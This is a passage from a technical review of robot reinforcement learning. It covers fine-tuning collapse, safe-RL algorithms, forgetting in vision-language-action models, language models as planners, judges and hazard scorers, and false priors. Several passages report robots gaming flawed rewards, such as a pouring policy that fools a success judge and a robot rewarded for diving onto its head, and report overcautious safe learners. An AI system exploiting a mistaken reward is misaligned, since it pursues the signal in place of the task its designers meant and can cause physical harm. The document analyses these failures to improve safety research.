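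The policy can also lose its skill by imitating itself. Many methods include an imitation term during fine-tuning to keep the policy close to the demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, this term makes the policy copy its own recent attempts, which are few and similar, so it loses actions it hasn't used lately. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) instead froze the part of the policy that had learned by imitation and let the value estimate guide the choice of action. This worked better with all three algorithms tested, across 35 simulated tasks. In a task with two cubes, final success was 85% when imitation stopped at once and 40% when it continued throughout. A warm-up of 25,000 steps prevented performance from collapsing, but freezing still gave much better results. The frozen part had to represent several ways of acting, because performance collapsed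 even with freezing when a simpler policy centred on one action was used.

In EXPO-FT, the robot learned faster when π0.5 kept training by imitation. This seems to contradict the collapse that Islam and colleagues report, but π0.5 imitated only human examples and the robot's own successful attempts, so it avoided the conditions they blame for the collapse.

In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) found that earlier methods could lose performance during fine-tuning even with both old data and a warm-up. They suggest that worse policies lie between the pretrained policy and the fine-tuned one, so training has to pass through them. To test this, they blended the weights of the two networks in different proportions. In the kitchen and door-opening tasks, where earlier methods lost performance, the blends also performed badly. In a hopping task, three of the four methods had no drop, and their blends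 improved steadily from the pretrained network to the fine-tuned one. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because training doesn't have to follow a straight line between the two networks. The paper's own method shapes the value estimate during pretraining so that it rises towards actions common in successful recordings. It avoided the drop in all six simulated tasks and cut regret by 34% to 58% in four of them, compared with the best alternative.

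### Safe-learning algorithms from a pretrained start

Standard algorithms for enforcing a safety budget, which might protect the agent during this unstable period, have done badly when started from a pretrained policy. In their study of failure prediction, Li and colleagues gave the same pretrained policy to three such algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian uses the adjustable penalty λ, P3O uses another form of penalty, and CPO restricts each update to keep the policy within its budget. The table compares the average reward per episode of these algorithms and Li and colleagues' method after a million steps.

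| Method | Bounded Push | Bounded Soccer | Fragile Push Wall | Obstructed Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-Aware RL | 4,594 | 2,277 | 3,220 | 1,227 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 421 | 405 | 269 | 544 |
| P3O | 95 | 599 | −279 | 456 |
| CPO | 156 | 693 | −995 | 47 |

Results varied widely between the three runs of each algorithm, but most of the gaps are too large for this variation to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that safe-learning objectives lead the robot into situations where its pretrained knowledge no longer helps, and that the algorithms may be fundamentally incompatible with pretraining. They didn't test this. They don't report failure counts for the three algorithms, so the low rewards could reflect excessive caution, repeated accidents or loss of skill.

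In Li and colleagues' study, the unprotected method, Uni-O4, uses PPO without a safety penalty, and it improved on all three physical tasks. Ordinary PPO updates therefore don't necessarily destroy a pretrained policy, which suggests that the safety penalty caused the decline. But Uni-O4 also started with a pretrained value estimate, while Li and colleagues mention only a shared policy for the three safe algorithms. If those algorithms started with random value estimates, their first updates would have been close to arbitrary.

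Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, looked for causes more directly. In a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, a safe learner with a pretrained policy and value estimates ended up worse than one that started from scratch. The pretrained learner stayed far below the limit and earned little reward, so its problem was excessive caution.

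One paper gives two reasons why a good starting policy can get worse during fine-tuning. The first is that most recorded actions had no safety cost, and pretraining deliberately raised the predicted cost of unrecorded ones. The robot therefore kept to familiar actions even when others were safe and better. The second is that pretraining doesn't supply the right starting value for λ, and the usual small updates correct it slowly.

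In a made-up example where the cost stays 15 below the limit and each update changes λ by 0.01 times that gap, λ falls by 0.15 per update. If λ starts at 30, it would take 200 updates to reach zero, and until then the penalty would discourage useful exploration. If λ starts too low, reward dominates the early updates, and the robot may exceed the limit before λ rises enough to prevent it.

Chen and colleagues re-estimated the values of the pretrained policy from the old data without the pessimism, and made λ respond faster to violations. The learner then quickly found a policy with much higher reward within the cost limit. This is evidence against a fundamental incompatibility, at least in simulation. These findings don't fully explain Li and colleagues' results, because their policy came from ordinary demonstrations and reward-based training, without a pessimistic cost estimate.

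### The drop in large pretrained models

Vision-language-action models can lose performance in the same way. In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) pretrained such models with Cal-QL, then fine-tuned them with and without a warm-up. In simulation, success without a warm-up fell as soon as practice began, and the robot needed 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach 80% success at stacking cubes. On a physical arm, with a warm-up and no human takeovers, average success on six tasks rose from 48% to 98%. Zhang and colleagues omitted the warm-up only in simulation, so the physical results don't show how large a drop the warm-up prevented. The clearest collapse on hardware so far is that of ToddlerBot, the small humanoid on ropes.

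Some models improve without a visible drop. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that π0's success rate on a cube-transfer task rose steadily from about 40% to more than 65%. However, the published curve is smoothed, which could hide a short dip.

Three papers tested whether a model forgets old tasks as it learns new ones. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA-OFT by trial and error on a series of simulated tasks and found almost no forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied imitation learning in simulation, with models including NVIDIA's GR00T. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*,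 trained π0.5 by imitation on physical arms. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost on earlier tasks.

| Model | Setting | Training on later tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | Trial and error | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | Imitation | 78.7 |
| GR00T | Simulation | Imitation | 75.2 |
| GR00T | Simulation | Imitation, with some old data | 0.4 |
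| π0.5, one arm | Physical | Imitation | 81.0 |
| π0.5, one arm | Physical | Imitation, with some old data | None (gained 1.5) |

The studies average their scores differently, but together they show that pretraining alone doesn't prevent forgetting. The models kept their earlier skills when they learned by trial and error or kept training on some old data.

Trial and error probably helps prevent forgetting because it mainly changes how often the model chooses actions that it already produces. Imitation pulls the model towards the demonstrator's actions, even if the model was unlikely to choose them before. But trial and error was not sufficient by itself in the OpenVLA-OFT experiments, where forgetting returned when the researchers used a much smaller network or replaced low-rank updates with full fine-tuning.

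Pretrained models need less old data. With 2% of the old data, large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, while small models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. Skills that seemed lost returned after a few steps of retraining, so part of this loss was what Zhou and colleagues call unlearning.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests exaggerate resistance to forgetting, because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. They found severe forgetting in physical robot arms trained by imitation, but they didn't test trial-and-error learning. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenVLA-OFT would also resist forgetting on physical robots.

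### When the drop is dangerous

Even a temporary drop in performance adds failures. In a hypothetical example, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time fails about 20 times in 100 attempts. If fine-tuning lowers its success rate to 20% for the first 40 attempts and raises it to 95% for the other 60, it fails about 32 + 3 = 35 times. Fine-tuning produces a better policy but causes about 75% more failures over those 100 attempts.

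When a policy gets worse during fine-tuning, the robot fails more often. The extra failures only waste time if the robot is holding a plastic peg and stops short of the hole. If it is holding a glass, each extra failure may break something, and engineers can't undo that damage by restoring the old policy from a saved copy.

When a robot moves fast, people have less time to notice that its policy has changed. A robot running at 3 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in the half-second it might take a person to react. Zhang and colleagues warn that unreliable value estimates can cause dangerous, erratic movements on physical robots. Fine-tuning may also make the robot faster. Physical Intelligence's *RL Token* (2026) reports that minutes to hours of practice made a robot up to three times as fast at the hardest part of tasks such as driving screws and plugging in cables. The same method's early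 movements looked jittery in BEE's tests.

An unsupervised robot can keep failing long after a supervisor would have stopped it, and average success can hide the loss of a single task. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters on seven simulated tasks at once. They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate fell below half its starting level. With a fixed amount of random variation in the robot's actions, at least one task collapsed in two of three runs. When the model learned how much variation to use, four to six tasks collapsed in every run. A task that reaches zero success may never recover, because the robot no longer receives any reward for it.

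Yardımcı and Çoğurcu prevented these collapses, by their main measure, with a controller that adjusts the variation at every step, but none of the methods improved on the starting policy. The controller uses the least variation in familiar situations with high value estimates, and the most in unfamiliar ones where the estimates are low or disagree. This preserved the model's skills in simulation, but on a physical robot, a random movement may be most likely to cause an accident in those same unfamiliar situations.

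## Language models as planners, judges and sources of warnings

General knowledge could help a robot most in unfamiliar situations, where random movements are riskiest. A language model trained on many descriptions of kitchens and burns, for example, could provide information about hot pans to a robot that has never encountered one. Engineers use language models, usually versions that also take images or video, for four purposes in robot learning.

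| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How an error becomes a physical act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing actions | The task and the current scene | A plan, a program or a suggested movement | The robot makes the wrong movement |
| Writing rewards and simulation settings | The task and a description of the simulator | A reward formula, or ranges for friction and mass | The robot perfects the wrong behaviour in simulation, then performs it on hardware |
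| Judging success | Images of an attempt and the goal | Success or failure, or a progress score | A failure earns a reward, so the robot repeats it |
| Warning of danger | The current scene, sometimes with a planned action | A risk score or a named hazard | Training leaves a dangerous movement unpenalised |

A bad proposal from a language model can cause an accident on the robot's next movement. Errors in the model's other jobs mostly affect the robot through training, so it may practise for a long time before it behaves badly, and engineers then can't trace the behaviour to a single wrong command.

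### Proposing actions

In Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors, the method behind the door-opening arm, GPT-4V's program suggests a movement at each step, but the robot doesn't have to follow it. Ye and colleagues train the policy to minimise

−Q + L_success + L_prior,

where Q is the value estimate for the policy's action. L_success measures how far the policy departs from earlier attempts that the judge approved, and L_prior how far it departs from the program's suggestion. If the policy and the suggestion are both bell curves with spread σ, the penalty for each component of the movement is

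(a − m)²/(2σ²),

where a is the policy's average action and m is the suggestion. With σ = 0.1, a departure of 0.2 costs 2. A success is worth 100, so a departure that raises the chance of an imminent success by 5 percentage points adds almost 5 to Q, more than it costs. This left the arm free to correct the program's premature pulling on the door.

The physical arm followed only the program for its first ten attempts at each task. After that, it compared its own proposed action with the program's at every step and took the one with the higher value estimate. It chose its own action more often as it learned.

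Ye and colleagues introduced these two measures to make exploration safer. The measures probably did so, since the arm avoided a beginner's random movements, but the program alone succeeded in only 22% of tests, so most of the first ten attempts must have failed. The main results are success rates and do not include counts of collisions, drops or excessive forces for either this arm or the one that started from random behaviour. Those counts would have tested most directly whether a language model makes exploration safer.

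The researchers tested the effect of poor suggestions in eight simulated tasks, using a video-generating model as the source of the prior policy. They first reduced each component of a suggested movement to −1, 0 or 1, which left only a rough direction. The robot learned about as well as before, except that harder tasks, such as picking an object from a bin, took longer. When they also added random noise to half of the suggestions, the robot still reached 100% success in many tasks. Inverting 20% of the suggestions had little effect, but the robot struggled when they inverted 50%.

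Random noise has no preferred direction, so noisy suggestions still point the right way on average. Inverting a fifth of them reduces the average to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its original strength, and inverting half reduces it to zero. A language model's mistakes are rarely this random. If it has wrongly learned that a lid unscrews clockwise, it will suggest the wrong direction every time, which is worse than the hardest condition in the test.

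In current systems, a language model often plans while a separate policy moves the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that processes video, breaks a task into steps and calls a vision-language-action model to execute each one. Such a planner can choose a bad step or move on before the current step is complete. If it marks a rubbish bag as tied too early, the robot lifts an open bag. Some planners request human help when their confidence is low.

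### Writing rewards and simulation settings

A language model can also shape learning before the physical robot moves. DrEureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to automate two parts of simulation training that engineers normally tune by hand. GPT-4 received a task description and instructions to keep the behaviour safe, and wrote several candidate reward functions in code. The system trained a policy on each, sent the results to GPT-4, and prompted it for improved versions.

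The system then varied one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the best policy still worked. GPT-4 used these ranges to choose how widely each property should vary during the final round of training. The resulting policies were competitive with those from human-designed settings, and a four-legged robot learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

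Testing in simulation catches rewards that fail there, but it can't reveal a mistake that is also built into the simulator. If GPT-4 chose a friction range that left out wet tiles, the robot might step onto one at full speed. A flawed reward can also make bad behavior look like success, as when Smith's four-legged robot earned reward for diving onto its head. People wrote that reward, and a language model can make the same kind of mistake faster and in more versions of a reward.

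Hardware trials can expose such errors, as they did with HuGo's button-pressing humanoid, but the language model can correct them only after the robot has physically failed.

### How a false success spreads

A judge's mistakes matter more than a planner's because they change the robot's goal. When Ye and colleagues removed one prior at a time in simulation, performance fell most without the success reward. Removing the policy prior reduced performance mainly on the difficult tasks.

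In their method, a false success affects the policy twice. The attempt earns the reward of 100, which raises the value estimate for everything the robot did, and it goes into a store of successful attempts that the policy imitates. How much this matters depends on how often the robot really succeeds. If s is its true success rate, f the share of failures that the judge approves, and t the share of successes that it recognises, then

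false share of rewarded attempts = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + ts].

The next table applies the formula to two of the judges that Ye and colleagues measured. GPT-4V missed no successes in the plant-watering task but had a false-positive rate of 25%, taken here as the share of failures it approved. A small network trained for the simulated tasks missed 9.9% of successes and approved 1.7% of failures.

| Robot's true success rate | False share with GPT-4V | False share with the small network |
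|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 26% |
| 30% | 37% | 4% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.5% |

A judge with the same error rates therefore does far more harm to a beginner than to a competent robot. This is a reason to combine priors, since a policy that starts at 30% success leaves fewer failures for the judge to approve by mistake. The watering robot started with a program that succeeded in 3 of 10 tests and ended at 8 of 10, so it learned despite the false positives. With the small network as judge, the simulated robot did only slightly worse than with perfect rewards.

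The formula assumes that the judge's error rate stays fixed, but training can raise it. Suppose one way of pouring waters the plant 60% of the time. Another, with the spout turned slightly away, always pours the water onto the table, but the judge marks it as a success 75% of the time. The second way gets more reward, so the robot uses it more and more, and the false-positive rate rises. Ye and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's actual errors in this task to the difficulty of orienting the spout correctly.

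### How accurate the judges are

Zhai and colleagues built a specialised judge, VLAC, because they describe general vision-language models as imprecise about geometry, sensitive to camera angle and lighting, and poor at recognising failed attempts, with scores that can jump from one frame to the next. Poor recognition of failures is the most dangerous of these weaknesses for a learning robot, because failed attempts are then scored as successes.

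VLAC learns about progress from the order of frames in recordings of successful attempts. For a recording with T frames, the progress from frame i to a frame Δt later is

Δt/(T − i).

In a 100-frame recording, moving from frame 20 to frame 60 counts as 40/80, or half of the remaining task. For judging completion, the researchers labeled frames from the first 80% of a recording as unfinished and those from the last 5% as finished. They left the frames in between unlabeled because the exact moment of completion is uncertain. To teach the model that not all movement is progress, they paired some recordings with the wrong task description and set the progress to zero. They also set it to zero when two frames differed by less than 1% in their pixels.

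These rules let researchers use thousands of hours of video without labelling each frame by hand, but they contain little information about safety. Setting a glass down gently and banging it down can produce the same first and last images. The last millimetre of inserting a plug may also change too few pixels to count as progress.

Hansen and Xu report results for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer general judge released in July 2026. It sorts video frames into five levels of task completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and is right 57.4% of the time. The other frontier models they tested scored lower, and guessing would score 20% if the levels were equally common. Some of the model's errors are probably small, such as placing a frame at 39% completion in the 40–60% level.

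The model does better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy is 91.3%, and its answers are off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres per second, that is 48 millilitres too much or too little. Such an error hardly matters in a reward given after the attempt, but a late command to stop pouring can spill hot coffee on someone's hand.

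ER 2 also judges success from continuous video instead of snapshots, so it can detect spills and slips that a final image wouldn't show. With GPT-4V as judge, a robot could have knocked over a cup on its way to water the plant and still received full reward if the plant looked watered in the last image and the judge ignored the cup.

### Turning warnings into a safety cost

Training can penalise such damage if it uses a separate warning about danger. SafeVLA (2025) fine-tunes vision-language-action models with a safety budget and the usual adjustable penalty λ. In its test tasks, Safety-CHORES, a wheeled robot with an arm has to find or fetch objects in simulated homes. The hazards include blind corners, fragile collections, precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment.

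Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace hand-labelled costs for each step with scores from a vision-language model. For navigation, the model Qwen3-VL-8B rates each camera image from 0 to 1 on five criteria, which the system combines with fixed weights:

risk = 5 × proximity + 4 × heading + 5 × contact + 2 × occlusion + 3 × lack of clearance.

A robot heading for a nearby chair might score 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, for a total risk of 7.8 out of 19. The system still needs one outside label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. It uses these labels to fit two numbers, A and B, that convert risk into a safety margin:

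margin = −(A × risk + B).

A positive margin means safe, and a negative margin means unsafe. With invented values of A = 0.5 and B = −3, the image of the chair has a margin of −0.9.

A second network then learns to look ahead. Ordinary value estimates add up future rewards, but this one tracks the worst margin to come. Its target for a situation s and an action a is

(1 − γ) × margin(s) + γ × min[margin(s), best estimate at the next step].

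Suppose the robot is in open space with a margin of 2, but the action leads to the situation with the chair, where the best estimate is −0.9. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.02 − 0.891 = −0.871, so the action counts as unsafe although nothing has gone wrong yet. This approach, which control theorists call Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, is used to check whether any later actions could still keep the robot safe.

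The estimate determines what the robot learns from each situation. Above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward, with no safety penalty. Below it, training drops the task reward and pushes the policy towards actions with higher safety estimates. SafeVLA instead weighs the task reward against a safety penalty in every situation, which can make a robot overcautious even in open space.

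The table shows average safety cost per episode and safe success. In the navigation tests, safety cost is the number of steps a robot spends too close to an obstacle. Safe success is the share of attempts that reach the goal without a violation.

| Simulated task | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Reduction | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% | 22% | 32% |
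| TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| Finding a place in a home | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% | 59% | 68% |
| Fetching an object in a home | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% | 34% | 49% |
| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in their results average 47%. Comparing total costs gives a 55% reduction. ShieldVLA had a lower cost and a higher success rate than SafeVLA in every task. It also performed better when the researchers changed colours and lighting. With both changed, the TurtleBot's cost rose to 10.7 with ShieldVLA, compared with 22.7 with SafeVLA.

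### When the warnings are wrong

If the model had overlooked the chair and given that situation a margin of 0.9, the target would have been 0.911 instead of −0.871. The robot would then have trained for reward alone while driving towards the chair. With a false alarm, the robot instead learns to avoid a harmless area and may never find a route through it.

An isolated false alarm affects more of the robot's estimates than an isolated miss. If a dangerous stretch lasts ten frames and the model misses one, the robot still gets a warning from the low margins of the other nine, because the estimate keeps the worst value. A single false alarm lowers the estimates for every earlier step that leads to it, unless the robot can go around. Isolated mistakes therefore tend to make the robot too cautious. If the model always misses a hazard, the robot gets no warning from neighbouring frames either.

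Tayal and Nambi found such a blind spot in the TurtleBot scores, which had the wrong sign when the camera was inside an obstacle. They showed a larger vision-language model pairs of images that the scorer had misranked and asked for a criterion that would separate them. The larger model proposed two additions, including how far an obstacle overlaps the space the robot occupies.

Even so, the scores for individual images were poor. AUROC, a common measure, is the chance that the scorer ranks a random unsafe image as more dangerous than a random safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter scorer reached 0.61 on difficult TurtleBot images with the added criteria, and 0.55 in the home navigation task. The home figure is probably too low because every image from an unsafe episode was labeled unsafe, including those from long before the accident.

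A weaker scorer led to almost the same behaviour. A 2-billion-parameter model gave all the criteria the same score on any given image, and its AUROC was 0.50 with the original criteria and 0.55 with the added ones. The TurtleBot trained with this scorer had a cost of 7.59, compared with 6.90 with the larger scorer and 14.6 for SafeVLA. Detailed knowledge of danger therefore seems to explain little of the improvement in this task, and ShieldVLA's lookahead and separation of safety from reward probably explain more.

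In another comparison, the researchers removed the language model and replaced its scores with a simple signal, +1 when safe and −5 on collision, leaving the rest of ShieldVLA unchanged. The TurtleBot's cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80 and the arm's from 3.50 to 1.20. But safe success also fell, from 54% to 31% for the TurtleBot and from 45% to 25% for the arm, because the robots became too cautious to finish the task. In the two home tasks, cost was lower with the language model's scores. On this evidence, graded warnings help a robot keep working near obstacles but don't consistently reduce unsafe behaviour.

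This is the closest comparison here between learning with and without a model's warnings, but it counts unsafe events only in 200 test episodes after training. The robots trained for between 1 and 25 million simulated steps, and Tayal and Nambi do not report how many unsafe events occurred during that training. Their method also needs enough experience close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the robot has to approach hazards to learn where the boundary lies. They have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

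### What models know about physical danger

Collisions are also a modest test of a language model's knowledge, since a robot can learn about them by bumping gently into things. It can't safely learn by trial and error that a child shouldn't swallow a grandparent's pills. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests knowledge of dangers like this one. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original version, which has 500,000 situations based on real scenes and hospital injury reports.

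*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a smaller second version with answers checked by people. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as a robot that can't lift more than 20 kg. In one scenario, based on a real report, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity, and predict what would happen if the robot alerted the grandmother.

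The researchers tested leading models from September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Ability | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the likely injury from text | 92.3% correct, average of the three models |
| Recognising severe risks from text | 88.7% correct, average of the three models |
| Predicting whether an action makes injury more or less likely | 74% correct, top models |
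| Rating the severity of injury after the action | 66% correct, top models |
| Timing the last chance to intervene in a video | Within 0.5 seconds in 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Respecting a robot's physical limits in an image | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, all models |

Performance fell as the questions moved from describing a danger to acting on it. Models also did worse when they saw a risk on video than when they read about it, with an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. On questions about physical limits, the three leading models made many of their errors on the shape and type of the gripper. When told that a simple clamp would let an unbalanced object rotate out of its grip, all three pointed to an unsafe place to grasp.

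A model can also identify a hazard correctly and still give an unsafe answer. One robotics model was shown a smoking rope, told not to touch anything hot from friction, and asked to point to the items it could safely handle. Its written reasoning correctly identified the rope as the hazard, but the model misread the task as a request to find the forbidden object and pointed to the hot section of the rope. A robot that moved its gripper there would have burned its sensors.

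Some of this is easy to improve. Jindal and colleagues trained the robotics model on 200 more examples, teaching it to list every object and check each one against the limit before answering. It then violated the limits less often than any of the leading models and handled the rope correctly. Its reasoning was also about half as long as before.

The September 2025 results are old for this field, and newer models probably do better. Hansen and Xu report significant gains for ER 2 in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, and say that it stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed once the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a further version of the benchmark that tests whether a planner refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain.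 In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind nevertheless tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transport.

### Hazards in words, hazards in the hand

The case for learning from text is strongest where a single mistake is unacceptable and the danger is well known. People have written a great deal about bleach, knives, boiling water and broken glass, and a robot can avoid all of them without knowing exactly how much force or heat causes an injury. Written warnings about these dangers remove some of the worst failures from training, which reduces both the chance of failure and the severity term in the harm formula.

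Text helps much less once the robot touches something. The word "fragile" doesn't specify how many newtons an egg can bear, and a photograph of a closed box doesn't show whether it holds feathers or books. The right grip also depends on the robot's own fingers, which few writers have described. Force and joint sensors measure these things directly, so the robot can learn them by trial and error on cheap objects while the language model keeps it away from dangerous ones.

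Neither source is reliable enough to use alone. A model that identifies 92.3% of hazards would make about four mistakes in 50 different hazardous situations. Naming the wrong injury isn't always dangerous, since a robot might be just as careful with a burn risk as with a poison. But the test told the models that an injury was possible, whereas a robot at work has to notice the hazard for itself. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a study in which a language-model judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe action sequences. That figure includes cases where the judge recognised a problem but picked out the wrong step, so it would have raised an alarm for some of the sequences counted as missed.

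Speed is another constraint. Smaller models can run on the robot and answer quickly, but in Jindal and colleagues' tests they were generally less accurate about danger. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. ShieldVLA avoids the delay of waiting for an answer by using its vision-language model only during training, but the finished policy then can't use the model to assess hazards that first appear after training.

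## Confident action on false beliefs

A robot may approach a hazard its training didn't cover as confidently as it approaches anything familiar. How long the mistake lasts depends on how firmly the robot holds the false belief and whether its actions produce evidence against it.

### Why a wrong prior persists

A simple Bayesian agent can represent its belief about an action as two counts, s safe outcomes and f harmful ones. It then rates the action's chance of being safe at

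s/(s + f).

The prior is the counts the agent holds before its first trial. Suppose pretraining leaves a robot as sure that it can cross a certain floor as if it had crossed it safely 98 times and fallen twice. It estimates a 98% chance of crossing safely, but the floor is wet and it falls every time. After k falls the estimate is 98/(100 + k), so it takes 97 falls in a row to bring it below 50%. If the robot instead started with counts of one safe crossing and one fall, a single fall would lower its estimate from 50% to 33%.

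Occasional successes make the false belief last longer. If the robot gets across 40% of the time, its estimate drops to 50% only after about 480 attempts, including about 288 falls. A stricter rule, under which the robot crosses only while its estimate is at least 90%, would stop it after nine falls in a row. But under that rule, the robot with counts of 1 and 1 never tries to cross the floor, whether it is wet or dry.

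The error comes from treating the 98 safe crossings as evidence about the real floor, when they took place in a simulator with better grip. The arithmetic is sound, and if the crossings had taken place on the real floor, it would be right to change the estimate slowly.

If the counts are reversed, the robot starts with 2 safe crossings and 98 falls for a floor that is actually dry. It would need 97 safe crossings in a row to rate the floor above 50%, but with an estimate of 2% it never attempts the first. An agent that learns only from its own actions therefore has to come to harm to correct a false belief that something is safe, just as the video game players had to die to find out that the ice cream was spikes. It may never correct a false belief that something is dangerous.

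### Fears that the agent never tests

An agent can also stop testing a belief for good reasons and still be wrong. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a small example. At each step, an agent chooses between a familiar action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an unfamiliar one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the unfamiliar action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are normalized so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

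Always choosing the familiar action is worth 0.5. Trying the unfamiliar one once, at the start, is worth

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the unfamiliar action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which the action pays by then, and the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is now worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

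which is less than 0.5, so the agent gives up exploring. If the unfamiliar action starts to pay at step 150, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its existence and never finds out.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a prior can trap an agent. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, which gives some probability to every computable world. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic prior", which puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. While the agent follows π, this world and the normal one produce identical observations, so no evidence can change their relative probability.

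Their construction has a parameter ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent's probability for the punishing world stays at 1/1.1, or 91%, for as long as it follows π. Departing from π is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the agent follows π whenever it expects π to bring more than 0.1. This holds even if π is absurd, and Leike notes that such a prior can keep AIXI in any loop that brings some expected reward.

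The dogmatic agent hasn't ruled out the truth, since every computable world keeps some probability, but it never has a reason to test its fear. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks a world at random, weighted by its beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were the true one, and then picks again. In the example with ε = 0.1, it would act on the normal world about one time in eleven and soon discover that departing from π is harmless. If the fear were justified, the same experiment would ruin the agent. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers Thompson sampling, so an agent that uses it in a dangerous world ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

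### The price of a slightly wrong prior

Most priors are only somewhat wrong, and for these Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated a limit on the damage. They compare an agent that uses Thompson sampling with the correct prior to one that uses it with a wrong prior. Over H decisions, the expected total rewards differ by at most

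2H²δB,

where B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. The distance δ between the priors is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event.

With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the wrong prior reduces total reward over ten decisions by at most 2 out of a possible 10. Over a hundred decisions the bound is 200, more than the 100 at stake, so it guarantees nothing. The bound grows with the square of the number of decisions because the wrong prior can change the agent's course at any decision, and each change can reduce reward at every remaining step. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss grows this fast, as long as δ is much smaller than 1/H.

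In a long enough run, an agent that keeps exploring recovers from almost any prior that gives the truth some probability. Simchowitz and colleagues study short tasks, such as recommending news articles to a visitor who may leave after a few clicks. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen is in a similar position, but the bound is less suited to robots because it measures only lost reward. Breaking an arm on the first decision counts as a loss of at most HB, the same as choosing the least rewarding action H times.

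### Reaching for things that aren't there

Vision-language-action models don't store counts or probabilities for beliefs like these, but in several simulation experiments they have still acted as if something false were true.

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms. Its test scenes differ from its training scenes only by tiny shifts in object position. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes much more. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot still made the grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the dressing. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't report how often they occurred or which model was used.

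They did measure success for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. With objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. Success also nearly collapsed after small changes to the task itself, such as a different target object. New colours, wordings or backgrounds generally reduced success less, though the effect varied between models. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) later ran the same benchmark in *VLAConf*. Averaged over all the benchmark's kinds of change, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 50% of attempts and π0.5 in 67%.

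The robot's training helps explain its behaviour. If the bottle always stands in the same place in the demonstrations, a model can imitate the demonstrator perfectly without checking that the bottle is there.

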